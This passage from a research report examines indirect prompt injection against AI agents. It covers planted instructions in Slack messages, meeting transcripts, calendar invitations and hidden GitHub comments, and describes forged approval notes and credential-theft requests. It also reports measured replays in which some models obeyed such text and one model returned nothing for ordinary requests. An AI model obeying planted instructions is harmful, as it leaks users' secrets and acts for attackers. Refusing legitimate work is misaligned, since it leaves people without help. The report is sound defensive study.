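In February 2026, Slack (2026) released its own MCP server as an official alternative, along with the Real-time Search API. Slack lists Claude, Claude Code, Cursor and Perplexity among the products that can use the server. An agent connected to it can search messages and files, read a channel's full history, upload files, and send messages to any type of conversation.

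This connector alone can supply all three parts of the trifecta. A user may let the agent search private channels, public channels contain text from many people, and a message posted to a channel shared with another company would be visible to that company. With Cursor or Claude Code, the agent may also be able to read files on a developer's computer, as Cursor did in Simakov's tests with Jira.

The security section of Slack's documentation for the server warns users about connecting other MCP servers at the same time, telling them to "think carefully before mixing them together". That is good advice, but the page doesn't mention prompt injection or the possibility that a message already in Slack could be hostile. A reader could easily conclude that the Slack connector is safe as long as it is the only one connected.

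Slack does restrict searches through its Real-time Search API:

- An app can search a user's private channels and direct messages only if both an admin and the user agree.
- Guests can't use apps that rely on Slack's AI features.
- A search that starts in a public channel returns only public results.
- A search that starts in a channel shared with another company returns results from that channel alone.

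These rules control who can read the results, but they don't limit whose messages can appear in them. A guest can't run an AI search, but a member's search can return what the guest wrote. The API also returns messages from channels shared with other companies, so text written by those companies' employees can reach a member's assistant. Kemple writes that an agent can find only what the person asking is allowed to see. Slack AI already met that standard in 2024, because the victim was allowed to see both messages.

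Slack keeps better records of authorship than many bug trackers. The sample search results in its documentation include each author's name and user ID, so ordinary software could look up the account and reduce an agent's permissions when a result comes from a guest or another company. It would still need a separate rule for emails, webhook posts and uploaded files, because the account that posted them may not be the writer's.

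Slackbot can now use MCP to connect to other products, including Jira and Salesforce's customer database. According to Slack, administrators have to approve each connection, and the first release only reads data. Tools that change or delete something will require the user's confirmation every time. Slack tells chief information officers that "MCP in Slack isn't a new security surface", because Slackbot keeps to the permissions each user already has. This is reasonable as a claim about access, but connecting Jira also lets Slackbot read any text that has entered the tracker from customers' tickets, so more people can write text that Slackbot reads.

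Slack now lists prompt injection among the risks it tries to reduce. Its guardrails for its own AI features include context engineering (selecting and arranging what the model sees) and filtering web addresses to prevent phishing. The address filter directly targets the way the key was leaked in 2024. It may not help with an outside agent that uses Slack's MCP server, because Slack describes the guardrails as protection for its native features.

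Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* adds that real-time filters check users' queries for prompt injection. That can catch a user trying to misuse the assistant. But in PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim asked an innocent question, and the search retrieved a message containing the malicious text. To stop that attack, a filter would also have to check retrieved messages.

### The low-trust insider

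Suppose a furniture shop hires a freelance photographer and gives her a guest account in one public channel, where staff discuss product pictures. The shop has been careful by the usual standards, since she can't browse the other channels or use Slack's AI features.

But every member can search that channel. If a thief takes over the photographer's account and posts an instruction there, the finance manager's assistant may retrieve it when the manager asks about the photography budget, along with the manager's private messages about pay. The shop gave the photographer permission to talk to a few colleagues, but through the assistant, anyone using her account can influence the sessions of people she has never met.

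Restricting who can post in the busiest channels wouldn't solve the problem, because PromptArmor's attacker didn't need an existing channel and an ordinary member could create one. Slack lets owners restrict who creates channels, but members could still plant text in any public channel that accepts their posts.

It is safer to put guests in a private channel than in a public one, because Slack's AI search looks in a private channel only for its members. This keeps a guest's text away from everyone else's assistants. The same precaution works for channels that receive customers' emails or webhook posts. Colleagues in the private channel would still be exposed, and other staff would lose the ability to search its messages, which is one reason companies make channels public.

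## Who can put words into a call or meeting transcript?

A chat message usually comes with an account name, but an outsider on a call supplies a voice and often a name they typed themselves, and software has to work out who said what. Companies store the transcripts with their sales and customer records, where an agent may read them long after the call.

### From speech to a stored record

Suppose a fabric supplier is on a video call with the furniture shop's buyer. He laughs and says his last client told him to cancel every order more than a month old. He is telling a story about a bad client, but an agent that later reads a record of the call may find what looks like a request to cancel old orders.

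The call first has to be recorded. Gong, which records and analyses sales calls, scans employees' calendars to find meetings to record, according to its *How calls are recorded*. It can join a meeting as a virtual participant, and it then captures everyone who speaks.

Speech recognition turns the sound into text. Zoom describes this text as the input for captions, transcripts and other AI features, so a mistake in it can affect all of them. A plain transcript omits the supplier's laugh, and it may not show where the client's words begin and end, because people don't speak quotation marks aloud. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, lists non-verbal cues and people talking over one another among the difficulties. Georgetown University's *Meeting Record Features for Zoom* warns staff that any transcript or summary is likely to contain errors that people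 will need to correct.

Software then assigns each part of the text to a speaker. In *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of how well AI systems understand meetings, the systems compared a clip of each voice with samples from people in the same workspace. An outsider would normally have no sample on file.

Next, a language model writes a summary and a list of tasks. *OSynth* prompts the model for all the action items mentioned in the meeting, and a model could easily mistake the supplier's anecdote for one. The summary may also leave out the client's name. In *Be Forewarned* (2025), a Zoom customer complains that after three days of client interviews, the summaries omitted the names of everyone who was discussed but not present. Without the client's name, a reader can't tell that the supplier was repeating somebody else's words.

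Finally, the company files the call under a customer in its sales database. If Gong has named the wrong speaker, an employee can correct the name in the transcript and search results, but Gong's *Edit call details* notes that this doesn't change the customer account or sales opportunity linked to the call. An agent that looks up calls by customer could still find the call under the wrong one.

### Whose name goes on the words

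People who join a Zoom meeting without signing in type their own display name, according to Zoom support text quoted in *Can participants change their Display Name when joining a meeting through link*. Hosts can stop participants from renaming themselves during the meeting, but that doesn't verify the names they joined with. Utah State University's *Edit Your Display Name* warns students that the name they choose goes into the meeting's official records.

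Security advice conflicts on whether meeting participants should be allowed to change their display names. A benchmark in Tenable's *CIS Zoom Level 1 v1.0.0.audit* recommends allowing it, because participants need a way to identify themselves when a meeting has no registration. UW-Madison's *Hosts may enable attendees to change/modify their display name during an event* says the university turns renaming off by default and warns that enabling it may invite "Zoombombing", in which strangers disrupt a meeting. Both settings make sense for running a meeting, but neither proves who is speaking.

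A call recorder can make a typed name more convincing. Gong (2026) matches participants' entered names to those on the invitation, and accepts a shortened name if it is unique. An outsider who joined under an invited employee's name might therefore have their words stored as the employee's. Gong may also use voice samples from a company's own users, but only when it has no other way to identify the speaker, so a matching name could prevent that check. This is an inference from Gong's documentation, not a reported attack.

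Gong also uses the invitation to classify calls. Its *Understanding call recording* explains that a call is internal if all the invitees work for the company. If an employee forwards the link to a supplier who isn't on the invitation, the call could still count as internal, and an agent that trusts internal calls would also trust what the supplier says.

Speaker labels can be wrong or vague even when nobody is being deceptive. Microsoft Teams identifies speakers automatically but lets them hide their names, and Practical 365's *When You Need a Written Record of What People Said* describes the numbered labels that then appear. Meeting rooms also cause labeling problems in Teams, according to Microsoft, and in Gong. According to Zoom's *Using audio transcription for cloud recordings*, some speech has no known speaker, but users can later edit both the name and the words.

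| Situation | Name on the words |
|---|---|
| Several people share a device on a call that Gong records, except through its native Zoom connection | The person who opened the meeting |
| Several people share a room on a call that Gong records through that connection | The room's name and a number for each voice |
| A Teams meeting room has no speaker recognition | The room, in AI notes |
| A Teams user has hidden their identity | "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on |
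| Zoom can't identify the speaker | "Unknown Speaker" |

A transcript is most misleading when people share a device. If the supplier visits the shop and joins a call from the buyer's laptop, Gong may put everything he says under the buyer's name. The label "Unknown Speaker" is less informative but safer, because ordinary software can treat the words as coming from someone the company hasn't identified.

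An outsider can add words to a transcript by speaking during a transcribed meeting, but outsiders don't usually decide whether the company makes a transcript. Hosts and co-hosts control Zoom's recording features. In Teams, according to Microsoft, the organiser or a presenter starts transcription once an administrator has allowed it.

### Chat typed during a meeting

Participants can also reach an assistant in writing. Zoom's meeting summaries can draw on chat messages and shared screens as well as the transcript, if the host includes them, according to Brown University's *Zoom AI Companion Overview*. Zoom's assistant can also summarise the public chat when someone asks it about the meeting, according to the University of Minnesota. Chat saved to Zoom's cloud includes only messages sent to everyone during a cloud recording, as Stanford University's *Optimize Your Zoom Experience* explains.

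Chat is more useful to an attacker than speech because speech recognition can't garble a typed message, the message can contain a working link, and the other participants may be too busy talking to read it. A shared screen has similar advantages, since an outsider presenting slides chooses all the text on them.

An assistant that reads the text may also have access to much more sensitive material. ZoomMate, Zoom's current assistant, can draw on meetings, continuing meeting chats, emails, documents and connected business systems. Gong's Zoom app can request access to messages and responses to polls and questions, according to its listing in Zoom's app marketplace. That permission doesn't show that Gong puts the chat into its transcripts, so a company would have to test this with a harmless message.

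### Phone lines and voicemail

Anyone who can dial a support line can put words into the call's transcript. Caller ID is weak evidence of who is speaking, because callers can fake the number and a genuine number identifies only a phone.

When a phone system records each side of a call on its own channel, as many do, Gong labels one side as the employee and the other as the customer. The "customer" is simply the other party, who may never have bought anything.

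Some systems merge both voices into one channel. Gong separates them and uses the transcript to infer which voice belongs to the company, so it could mislabel a caller who talks like a support worker as an employee. Gong recommends voice identification for these recordings, but an administrator has to enable it and each employee has to opt in.

No employee is on the line during a voicemail to question the caller or end the call. If the phone system transcribes the message and opens a ticket, the caller has written to the support queue without an email address or an account. An agent that starts work on every new ticket would read this one like any other. This route is plausible, but this section cites no published incident of it.

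### Tests of spoken instructions

An attacker planting instructions by voice on a live call faces some obstacles. The other participants can hear the attacker, speech recognition may get an unusual word or web address wrong, and a summary may leave the instruction out. Voicemail has no live listeners, but the transcription may still contain errors and the summary may still omit the instruction.

Some voice agents skip the transcript and process sound directly. Researchers from Zhejiang University, Nanyang Technological University and the National University of Singapore attacked models of this type in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026). They made barely audible changes to ordinary audio that caused models to send emails, download files and search the web, according to CyberInsider.

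This result is serious for a voice agent that answers a support line. It doesn't transfer directly to an agent that reads stored transcripts, because the hidden signal would first have to make the speech recogniser output the attacker's words. Researchers had attacked speech recognition with hidden audio by 2019, but that is a different task from controlling a model that takes audio as input.

Other tests involve transcripts but no speech. In 2023, someone added instructions to the end of a YouTube video's transcript, and a ChatGPT plugin that summarised the video was vulnerable to them. Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, called this the first attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen in the wild. In a public attack competition, one entrant disguised typed instructions as the transcript of a voice memo attached to an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents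 to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives a success rate of 3.4 percent for about 103,000 attacks hidden in legitimate-looking content, but that figure covers many disguises, not just fake transcripts. QAwerk's *5 Prompt Injection Examples and How to Defend Against Each* reports weaknesses in the chatbot of Otter.ai, a meeting assistant, but the tester typed the instructions straight into the chatbot.

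None of these tests covers the full attack, in which an outsider speaks on a business call and an agent later obeys the transcript. The case for it is an inference from two facts: outsiders' words enter the record, and agents sometimes follow instructions in records.

A speaker can also influence the record without giving an agent any instructions. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) argues that people can adapt their speech to AI summaries by using phrases such as "key takeaway", repeating their points and speaking early in the meeting. Its examples are invented and it reports no experiment, but the worry is realistic for a sales team. A customer could use the same habits to make a discount they asked for look like one they were promised. A filter for malicious instructions wouldn't catch this, because there would be none in the transcript.

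### Calendar invitations

Someone who sends a meeting invitation can write to an assistant without attending the meeting. The evidence for this route is much stronger. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to attack Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. In most experiments, they put instructions in the title of an invitation, and the user triggered the attack by asking Gemini about upcoming events.

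The malicious event title reached Gemini's central model despite a design that should have limited the damage. This model, the orchestrator, plans each request and passes tasks to separate agents for the calendar, email or home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context stays private. But the calendar agent has to return event titles to answer the user's question, and it returned the malicious one with the rest. The orchestrator could then start a different agent on the attacker's behalf, often after the user's next ordinary reply.

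Using this route, Nassi and colleagues deleted a calendar event, opened a window, and switched on the lights and a boiler. On Android phones they also started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. A similar attack by email leaked information about the user's other messages.

The paper describes 14 scenarios and rates ten of them (71 percent) as high risk or worse, although its headline figure is 73 percent. It reports experiments for 11 of the scenarios. The phishing and self-spreading worm scenarios are extrapolated from other results, and the disinformation scenario relies on someone else's earlier demonstration. The paper gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. Its "very likely" ratings mostly reflect how little an attacker needs (a laptop, some skill and the victim's email address), not how often Gemini followed the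 attacker's instructions.

Google Calendar users can choose to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. The known-senders setting would stop many strangers, but not a colleague, a former partner or, quite possibly, a supplier who had written before. Nassi and colleagues add that Google warns users this setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it.

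Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required users to confirm more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Google said it had tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own products.

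The changes didn't end attacks of this kind. In August 2025 the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, reported another attack on Gemini, through notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Google patched it in mid-November by improving its classifiers, according to SecurityWeek.

In January 2026, Miggo Security published a calendar attack that leaked data without sending it to an outside website. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Miggo's researchers hid instructions in an ordinary invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised private meetings and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. In many companies, the other participants could read that description, possibly including the attacker (TechBriefly, *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors*, 2026). Google used a separate model to detect malicious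 prompts, but it missed the instructions because summarising meetings and creating an event are ordinary requests to a calendar assistant. Google has since patched this flaw too.

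## How often do outsiders plant instructions, and do they work?

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts or test systems. They show that an outsider could get instructions to an agent, but not how many outsiders try. GitHub is the easiest place to measure this, because anyone can read its public issues and pull requests. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published what they describe as the first large-scale study of text hidden there for AI agents. Their main finding was that attacks are rare. Both work for Radware, a security vendor, but this finding doesn't obviously help it sell its products.

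### How the GitHub census worked

The census covers about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Two thirds come from a complete crawl of the public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. The rest come from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which supplied comments and extended the study back to August 2025. Nakibly and Babo also checked the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

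Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for phrases that attackers often use, and 116 of the 123 candidates left after basic filtering were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, and others came from people reporting, discussing or testing for prompt injection. The census therefore searches for hidden text instead of particular wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, this means HTML comments, which GitHub never displays.

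| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, not counting known bots' markers | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a fast language model flagged | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items left after a check against project templates | 5,251 |
| Findings that people confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60 percent of the items that both models had flagged. Many projects provide a form for new issues or pull requests and put guidance in HTML comments, which are hidden once someone has filled in the form. GitHub copies this guidance into every new item, where it appears under the contributor's name. This is the reverse of what can happen in a private bug tracker, where an outsider's words can appear under a colleague's name. Without the check, instructions written by the projects would have been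 attributed to thousands of contributors.

The manual review changed the results even more for attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed on only 32. They found another 11 among items the model had put in a milder category. Relying on the model alone would have made the count of attacks more than 20 times too high.

### What people hide for agents to read

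Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. Most of the hidden text they found does not meet this definition.

| Use | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
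| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A form tells agents to leave a section for a person to complete |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | A bug report asks a sorting agent for the project's credentials |

The second and third uses are mostly routine. About 40 percent of the text that steers an agent's writing sets the language, tone or format for a team's AI reviewer, and 6 percent promotes a project. Of the restrictions in the crawl, 4 percent are traps, such as a request to add robot emojis to a pull request's title, which would reveal that an agent wrote it. A filter that treated every hidden instruction as hostile would be wrong about 98 percent of these findings.

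### The 43 attacks

The attacks amount to about one in every 3.3 million items. Thirty-nine were in issues, four were in pull requests, and none were in comments. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, such as the token an agent uses to access the repository. Sixteen were attempts to get the agent to do a side job for the attacker, and eight were attempts to forge its verdict. In one forgery, the attacker left a fake note for a sorting agent, claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue and instructing the agent to let it through.

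More than half of the attacks (24) targeted an agent that the project ran: 17 sorting agents, five build agents and two code reviewers. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which were among the first to use such agents publicly. Nine included the names of the agent's tools or output fields. Those names appear only in a project's workflow files, so the attackers had evidently read those files first.

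This concentration makes the overall rate a poor guide to any one project's risk. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the attacks. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the last of the four was number 28,901. Even counting everything filed since the repository opened, that is about one attack in 7,200, more than 400 times the GitHub average. The average is low because most repositories have no agent worth attacking.

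Eleven of the 43 attacks came from a single account, which filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day in June. The account asked any agent that took on the work to star its repositories and follow it. These issues were bait for other people's agents, not attempts by an outsider to write to a company. Of the other 32 attacks, 24 targeted a project's own agent. The crawl found 15 attacks in June, including these eleven, then five in July, eight in August and four in September, which are too few to show a trend.

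The other attackers are harder to identify. Six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack has worked, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of flaws. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years, so they weren't throwaways. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 clearly labelled harmless tests but counted any probe that could have collected real secrets. That rule is reasonable because the victim can't tell a researcher's successful probe from a criminal's, but it means the 43 may include many people looking for a bounty.

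The attacks tend to stay online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 still had their hidden text. Eight had been deleted, but seven of those were bait issues that disappeared when their owner removed the repositories. Microsoft's Wassette was the only targeted project that had deleted an attack. Some maintainers had closed the issues, which marks them as finished but leaves the text where an agent can read it.

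READMEs contained even fewer attacks. Among two million popular repositories, Nakibly and Babo found two distinct attacks, each also present in a renamed copy of its repository. In one, a project's lead developer had hidden an instruction telling visitors' agents to buy a cryptocurrency token. A search of 250,000 newly created repositories found none. These low counts are unsurprising, since a project's own maintainers write its README.

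### What the census leaves out

The census counts only text that people can't see, so it would have missed Khan's demonstration against Cline, which used an issue's visible title. It would also miss instructions in branch names, commit messages and the files that coding agents load as guidance. An attacker has little need to hide text from people if an agent starts work as soon as an issue appears.

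Finding no attacks in comments is weak evidence that there are none. The crawl didn't collect comments, and GH Archive no longer records most of GitHub. In August 2026, the archive held roughly 2 percent of the new issues that the crawl found. The models that screened the text may also have missed attacks, which the later manual review couldn't recover. The true number of attacks on GitHub must be higher than 43, by an unknown amount.

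The census also doesn't show whether any of these attacks worked, because it doesn't record what the projects' agents did when they read the posts.

### Notes that an outsider could forge

The largest group of findings is a possible route for future attacks. In the census, 178 projects that run several agents used hidden comments to share information between them. In one project, an agent claims an issue by posting a comment, waiting eight seconds and rereading the thread, and the earliest claim wins. In others, hidden notes specify which agent a script should assign an issue to, or what an AI reviewer should include in its report.

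Project insiders wrote 94 percent of these notes, but the format doesn't prove that an insider wrote any particular one. The notes are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can read one in the page's source and post a forgery that maintainers won't see on the formatted page. An agent or script that checks only for the right words will treat the forgery as the project's own.

The most dangerous notes to forge would be those that grant permission. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such notes in 10 projects, recording that someone approved a change, that it is ready to merge or that a check was skipped. They didn't examine whether the software that reads these notes checks who posted them, so they can't say how many forgeries would work. Software can make this check using GitHub's author associations.

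They found no attack that copied a project's real notes. The fake note to the sorting agent imitated the idea, but in a format the attacker had invented. Between June and September 2026, the rate of real notes in new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. Relatively few projects use them so far, and five of those account for 56 percent of the notes.

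### The open web

Two studies have looked for planted instructions on ordinary web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They matched 3,963 typical phrases, then reviewed the matches, partly in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Searches of two other services, which scan computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387.

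Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 findings per million items on GitHub with about 13 per million on the open web. The web figure is a little too high, because it divides all 15,387 injections by the archive's 1.2 billion addresses, which produced only 12,075 of them. The archive alone gives about 10 per million. The rates are still of the same order of magnitude, but the similarity means little because two thirds of the GitHub findings are projects' notes to their own agents.

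Website operators wrote about 81 percent of the injections in the archive, so most of them resemble text in a project's README more than an issue filed by an outsider. Another 18 percent were in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments and other user contributions account for less than 2 percent, or 220 injections, and these are the closest match to a stranger writing in someone else's support queue or issue tracker.

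Website operators mostly wanted to obstruct AI systems. The largest group of prompts, 8,894 in the full collection, was meant to disrupt or degrade an agent's work, usually by making it produce junk such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop agents from reusing content or personal data, and 3,100 to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 were meant to obtain confidential data. Khodayari and colleagues conclude from the wording that the few prompts designed to steal data or run commands were mainly aimed at customer-support agents. But these prompts were on web pages, so they don't show that anyone sent one to a help desk.

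Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl, in which the Gemini model classified the matches and people checked the results. The matches included pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI search, notices meant to keep agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious examples looked like crude experiments. Malicious examples increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so it is unclear how many pages that represents.

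The attacks on GitHub seem better prepared than those Google found. One likely reason is that a GitHub attacker can often read which agent will open the issue and what tools it has, whereas a web page's author has to guess which agents will visit. Help desks don't usually publish that information, so an attacker there would know less in advance.

### Job applications

Résumés are a closer comparison for private business systems, because outsiders send them to a company in the hope of a particular decision, and software often reads them first. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1 percent, for text that applicants had hidden, for example by making it white on a white background.

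More than 90 percent of the flagged résumés behind the 1 percent figure contained no instructions, only hidden skills, qualifications or phrases from the job advertisement that applicants hoped the software would match. People were doing this before language models commonly screened applications. Between 2019 and 2023, the rate in one of the two collections was already 0.6 to 0.8 percent.

Explicit instructions, such as an order to recommend the applicant, appeared in 9.5 percent of the flagged résumés in the more recent collection and 4.3 percent in the older one. That comes to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400. The rate is still far higher than on GitHub, even though the applicants used their own names and had something to lose if an employer noticed.

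The true rate could be somewhat lower than Zhang and colleagues' overall estimate, because their manual checks suggest that about 14 percent of the résumés their detector flags are false alarms. They call the estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector may also miss some hidden text. In their results, the rate peaked at about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025, although they write in the abstract that hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. The number of manipulated résumés kept rising in hireEZ's own matching product, but only because more people were applying.

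### Help desks, chat and call transcripts

No comparable count has turned up for private help desks, staff chat or call transcripts. Research papers contain malicious support messages, but researchers wrote or generated them as test material. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) includes a fake support ticket and a fake support conversation in a collection for testing detectors. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) sets out rules for composing realistic emails, including customer-support escalations. Such material can help measure how an agent or a detector responds to an attack, but not how often real customers send one.

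The other measurements don't fill this gap well. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their archive may underrepresent services that require a login, such as customer support. The GitHub rate comes from a site where most writers gain nothing by deceiving an agent. A customer who wants a refund has a motive more like a job applicant's, so one in 1,400 may be a better guide to the risk than one in 3.3 million. This is only an analogy, since refund requests and job applications differ in many other ways.

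A company with a large ticket archive could count planted instructions itself. It could start by searching the raw messages for text that staff can't see, but would then need to check whether the sender, an email program or the company's own form had added it.

### What happened when models read the planted text

To find out whether the 43 GitHub attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline. They gave five models the text of each attack and a short description of a job, such as sorting issues or reviewing code. The models could call tools to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were mock-ups that only recorded the calls. Each model responded once to each attack. The researchers then gave it the same item without the HTML comments to tell whether the hidden text had caused the model's response.

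| Model | Attacks obeyed, of 43 | No answer | No answer without the hidden text | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed the planted instructions fully in seven attacks and partly in one. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, probably because a false label looks more like a sorting agent's normal work than a request for a password does. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted sorting agents, and a company that has to process every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model for that job.

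The other four models obeyed none of the attacks, but two of them often failed to do the legitimate task. Opus returned nothing for 22 of the 43 items. It also returned nothing for six items after the hidden text was removed, which may matter more than losing an attacker's bug report. An agent that sometimes returns nothing for ordinary-looking requests would be a nuisance in a support queue, even if it never leaked anything.

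The four zeros are encouraging but not conclusive. With no successes in 43 single attempts, the attacks' true average success rate against a model could still be as high as about 7 percent. The replay tested only the first response, while a real attack can take several steps. The job descriptions only approximated the projects' own, and companies may be running older models. The replay also used each attack as its author posted it, but a determined attacker can reword an attack and try again, as Simakov did with Cursor.

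Khodayari and colleagues ran a larger test with a simpler task. They took 100 of the prompts they had found on web pages and asked 13 models to summarise those pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. In six cases a model recognised the instruction as malicious and obeyed it anyway. Many of the prompts asked for something harmless, such as a story, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would hand over a secret.

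Models followed 3.9 percent of the instructions overall when they received the page as plain text, and small models followed 8 percent. With the page's HTML intact, the overall rate fell to 1.1 percent, perhaps because the code showed that the text was hidden. Some of this drop is illusory, since a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mainly because the pages were too long for some models. Still, the result is a reason to check what a connector removes before it passes a ticket or chat message to an agent. Plain text is easier to process, but it may lack signs that an instruction was planted.

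A low success rate also matters more when agents read the same text repeatedly, as they may with an old issue or a message in a searchable channel. If an instruction has a 1 percent chance of working each time an agent reads it, and the readings are independent, the chance that it works at least once in a hundred readings is 63 percent.

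## Why not close these surfaces to outsiders?

A company could keep out most planted instructions by refusing text from strangers, but many of these surfaces exist to receive it. A help desk has to hear from people the company doesn't know, such as someone deciding whether to buy, someone who received another customer's parcel, or someone who can't sign in to their account. Open-source projects also rely on bug reports from strangers, because users run the software in situations the developers never see.

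Outsiders' reports can expose serious flaws, as one did in curl. This free tool for transferring data over the internet is built into phones, cars and online services. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could take over a program uploading a file to it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, calls this one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, although he thinks a successful attack is unlikely. The security team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

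Most people who report flaws to the curl project have never reported one to it before, and many use pseudonyms. If the project accepted reports only from people it already knew, it would lose most of its reporters. Two months before Tong's report, though, it had stopped accepting reports from nearly everyone.

### What curl restricted, and what followed

curl used to pay for vulnerability reports, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. During 2025 it received more and more reports that AI had made up. One described an attack on a function that didn't exist in curl, with faked output from a debugging tool. About one report in six had once turned out to be a real security flaw, but by early 2026 the figure was one in 20 or 30, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

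Stenberg first tried to discourage the bad reports without ending the payments. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could come back the next day with a new account. Shaming them in public worked a little better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying, on the theory that the money attracted the junk.

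How much this achieved is unclear. Reports fell sharply in February, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) suggests that the move may partly explain the drop. He also calls the move a mistake, because on GitHub the team couldn't publish invalid reports or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

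By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so ending the bounty didn't reduce the volume for long. The reports were also much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 percent, about what it had been before the flood of AI reports. Ending the bounty may have improved the quality, but AI tools were improving in the same months.

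At the bounty platform Bugcrowd, by contrast, submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks that March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. This fits Stenberg's theory about money, though Bugcrowd serves many companies and its reporters may differ from curl's in other ways.

In July curl went further and accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the HackerOne form would close until 3 August and that the team would ignore emailed reports. Customers with paid support contracts kept their access, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August.

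The closure was a success for the maintainers. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes immediate relief and time for neglected work. One report reached his private address, and he ignored it. Because curl assigns its own CVE numbers, it must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. The drawbacks he lists are small. Ordinary issues and pull requests piled up for a while, and curl had already delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever arrived in August.

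An attacker might have used a flaw that someone would otherwise have reported in July, which would have been a larger harm but harder to see. Stenberg thought this unlikely but said he didn't know yet. If Tong had found the September flaw at the start of July, her report would have waited a month.

The closure also did nothing to protect AI agents, because curl's issues and pull requests on GitHub stayed open. It didn't solve the problem of volume either. By October the maintainers were again close to their limit, and this time curl made its process more open. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- or medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90 percent of recent submissions were in that range. Stenberg accepts that attackers will learn of some flaws slightly earlier. The change also means that anyone's agent can now read many more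 reports from strangers.

### Other bounty programmes

curl's monthlong closure was unusual. Most of the other programmes that cut back in 2026 stopped paying for reports but went on accepting them.

Nextcloud, a file-sharing software company, suspended payments in April because of the number of bad AI-generated reports. heise online's *Due to AI* says the company still credits people for valid findings, but accepts only reports that they have checked by hand and can support with screenshots. It treats the rest as spam. Requiring screenshots means a careless report takes more work to send, although the debugging output in the fake curl report shows that people can invent evidence too.

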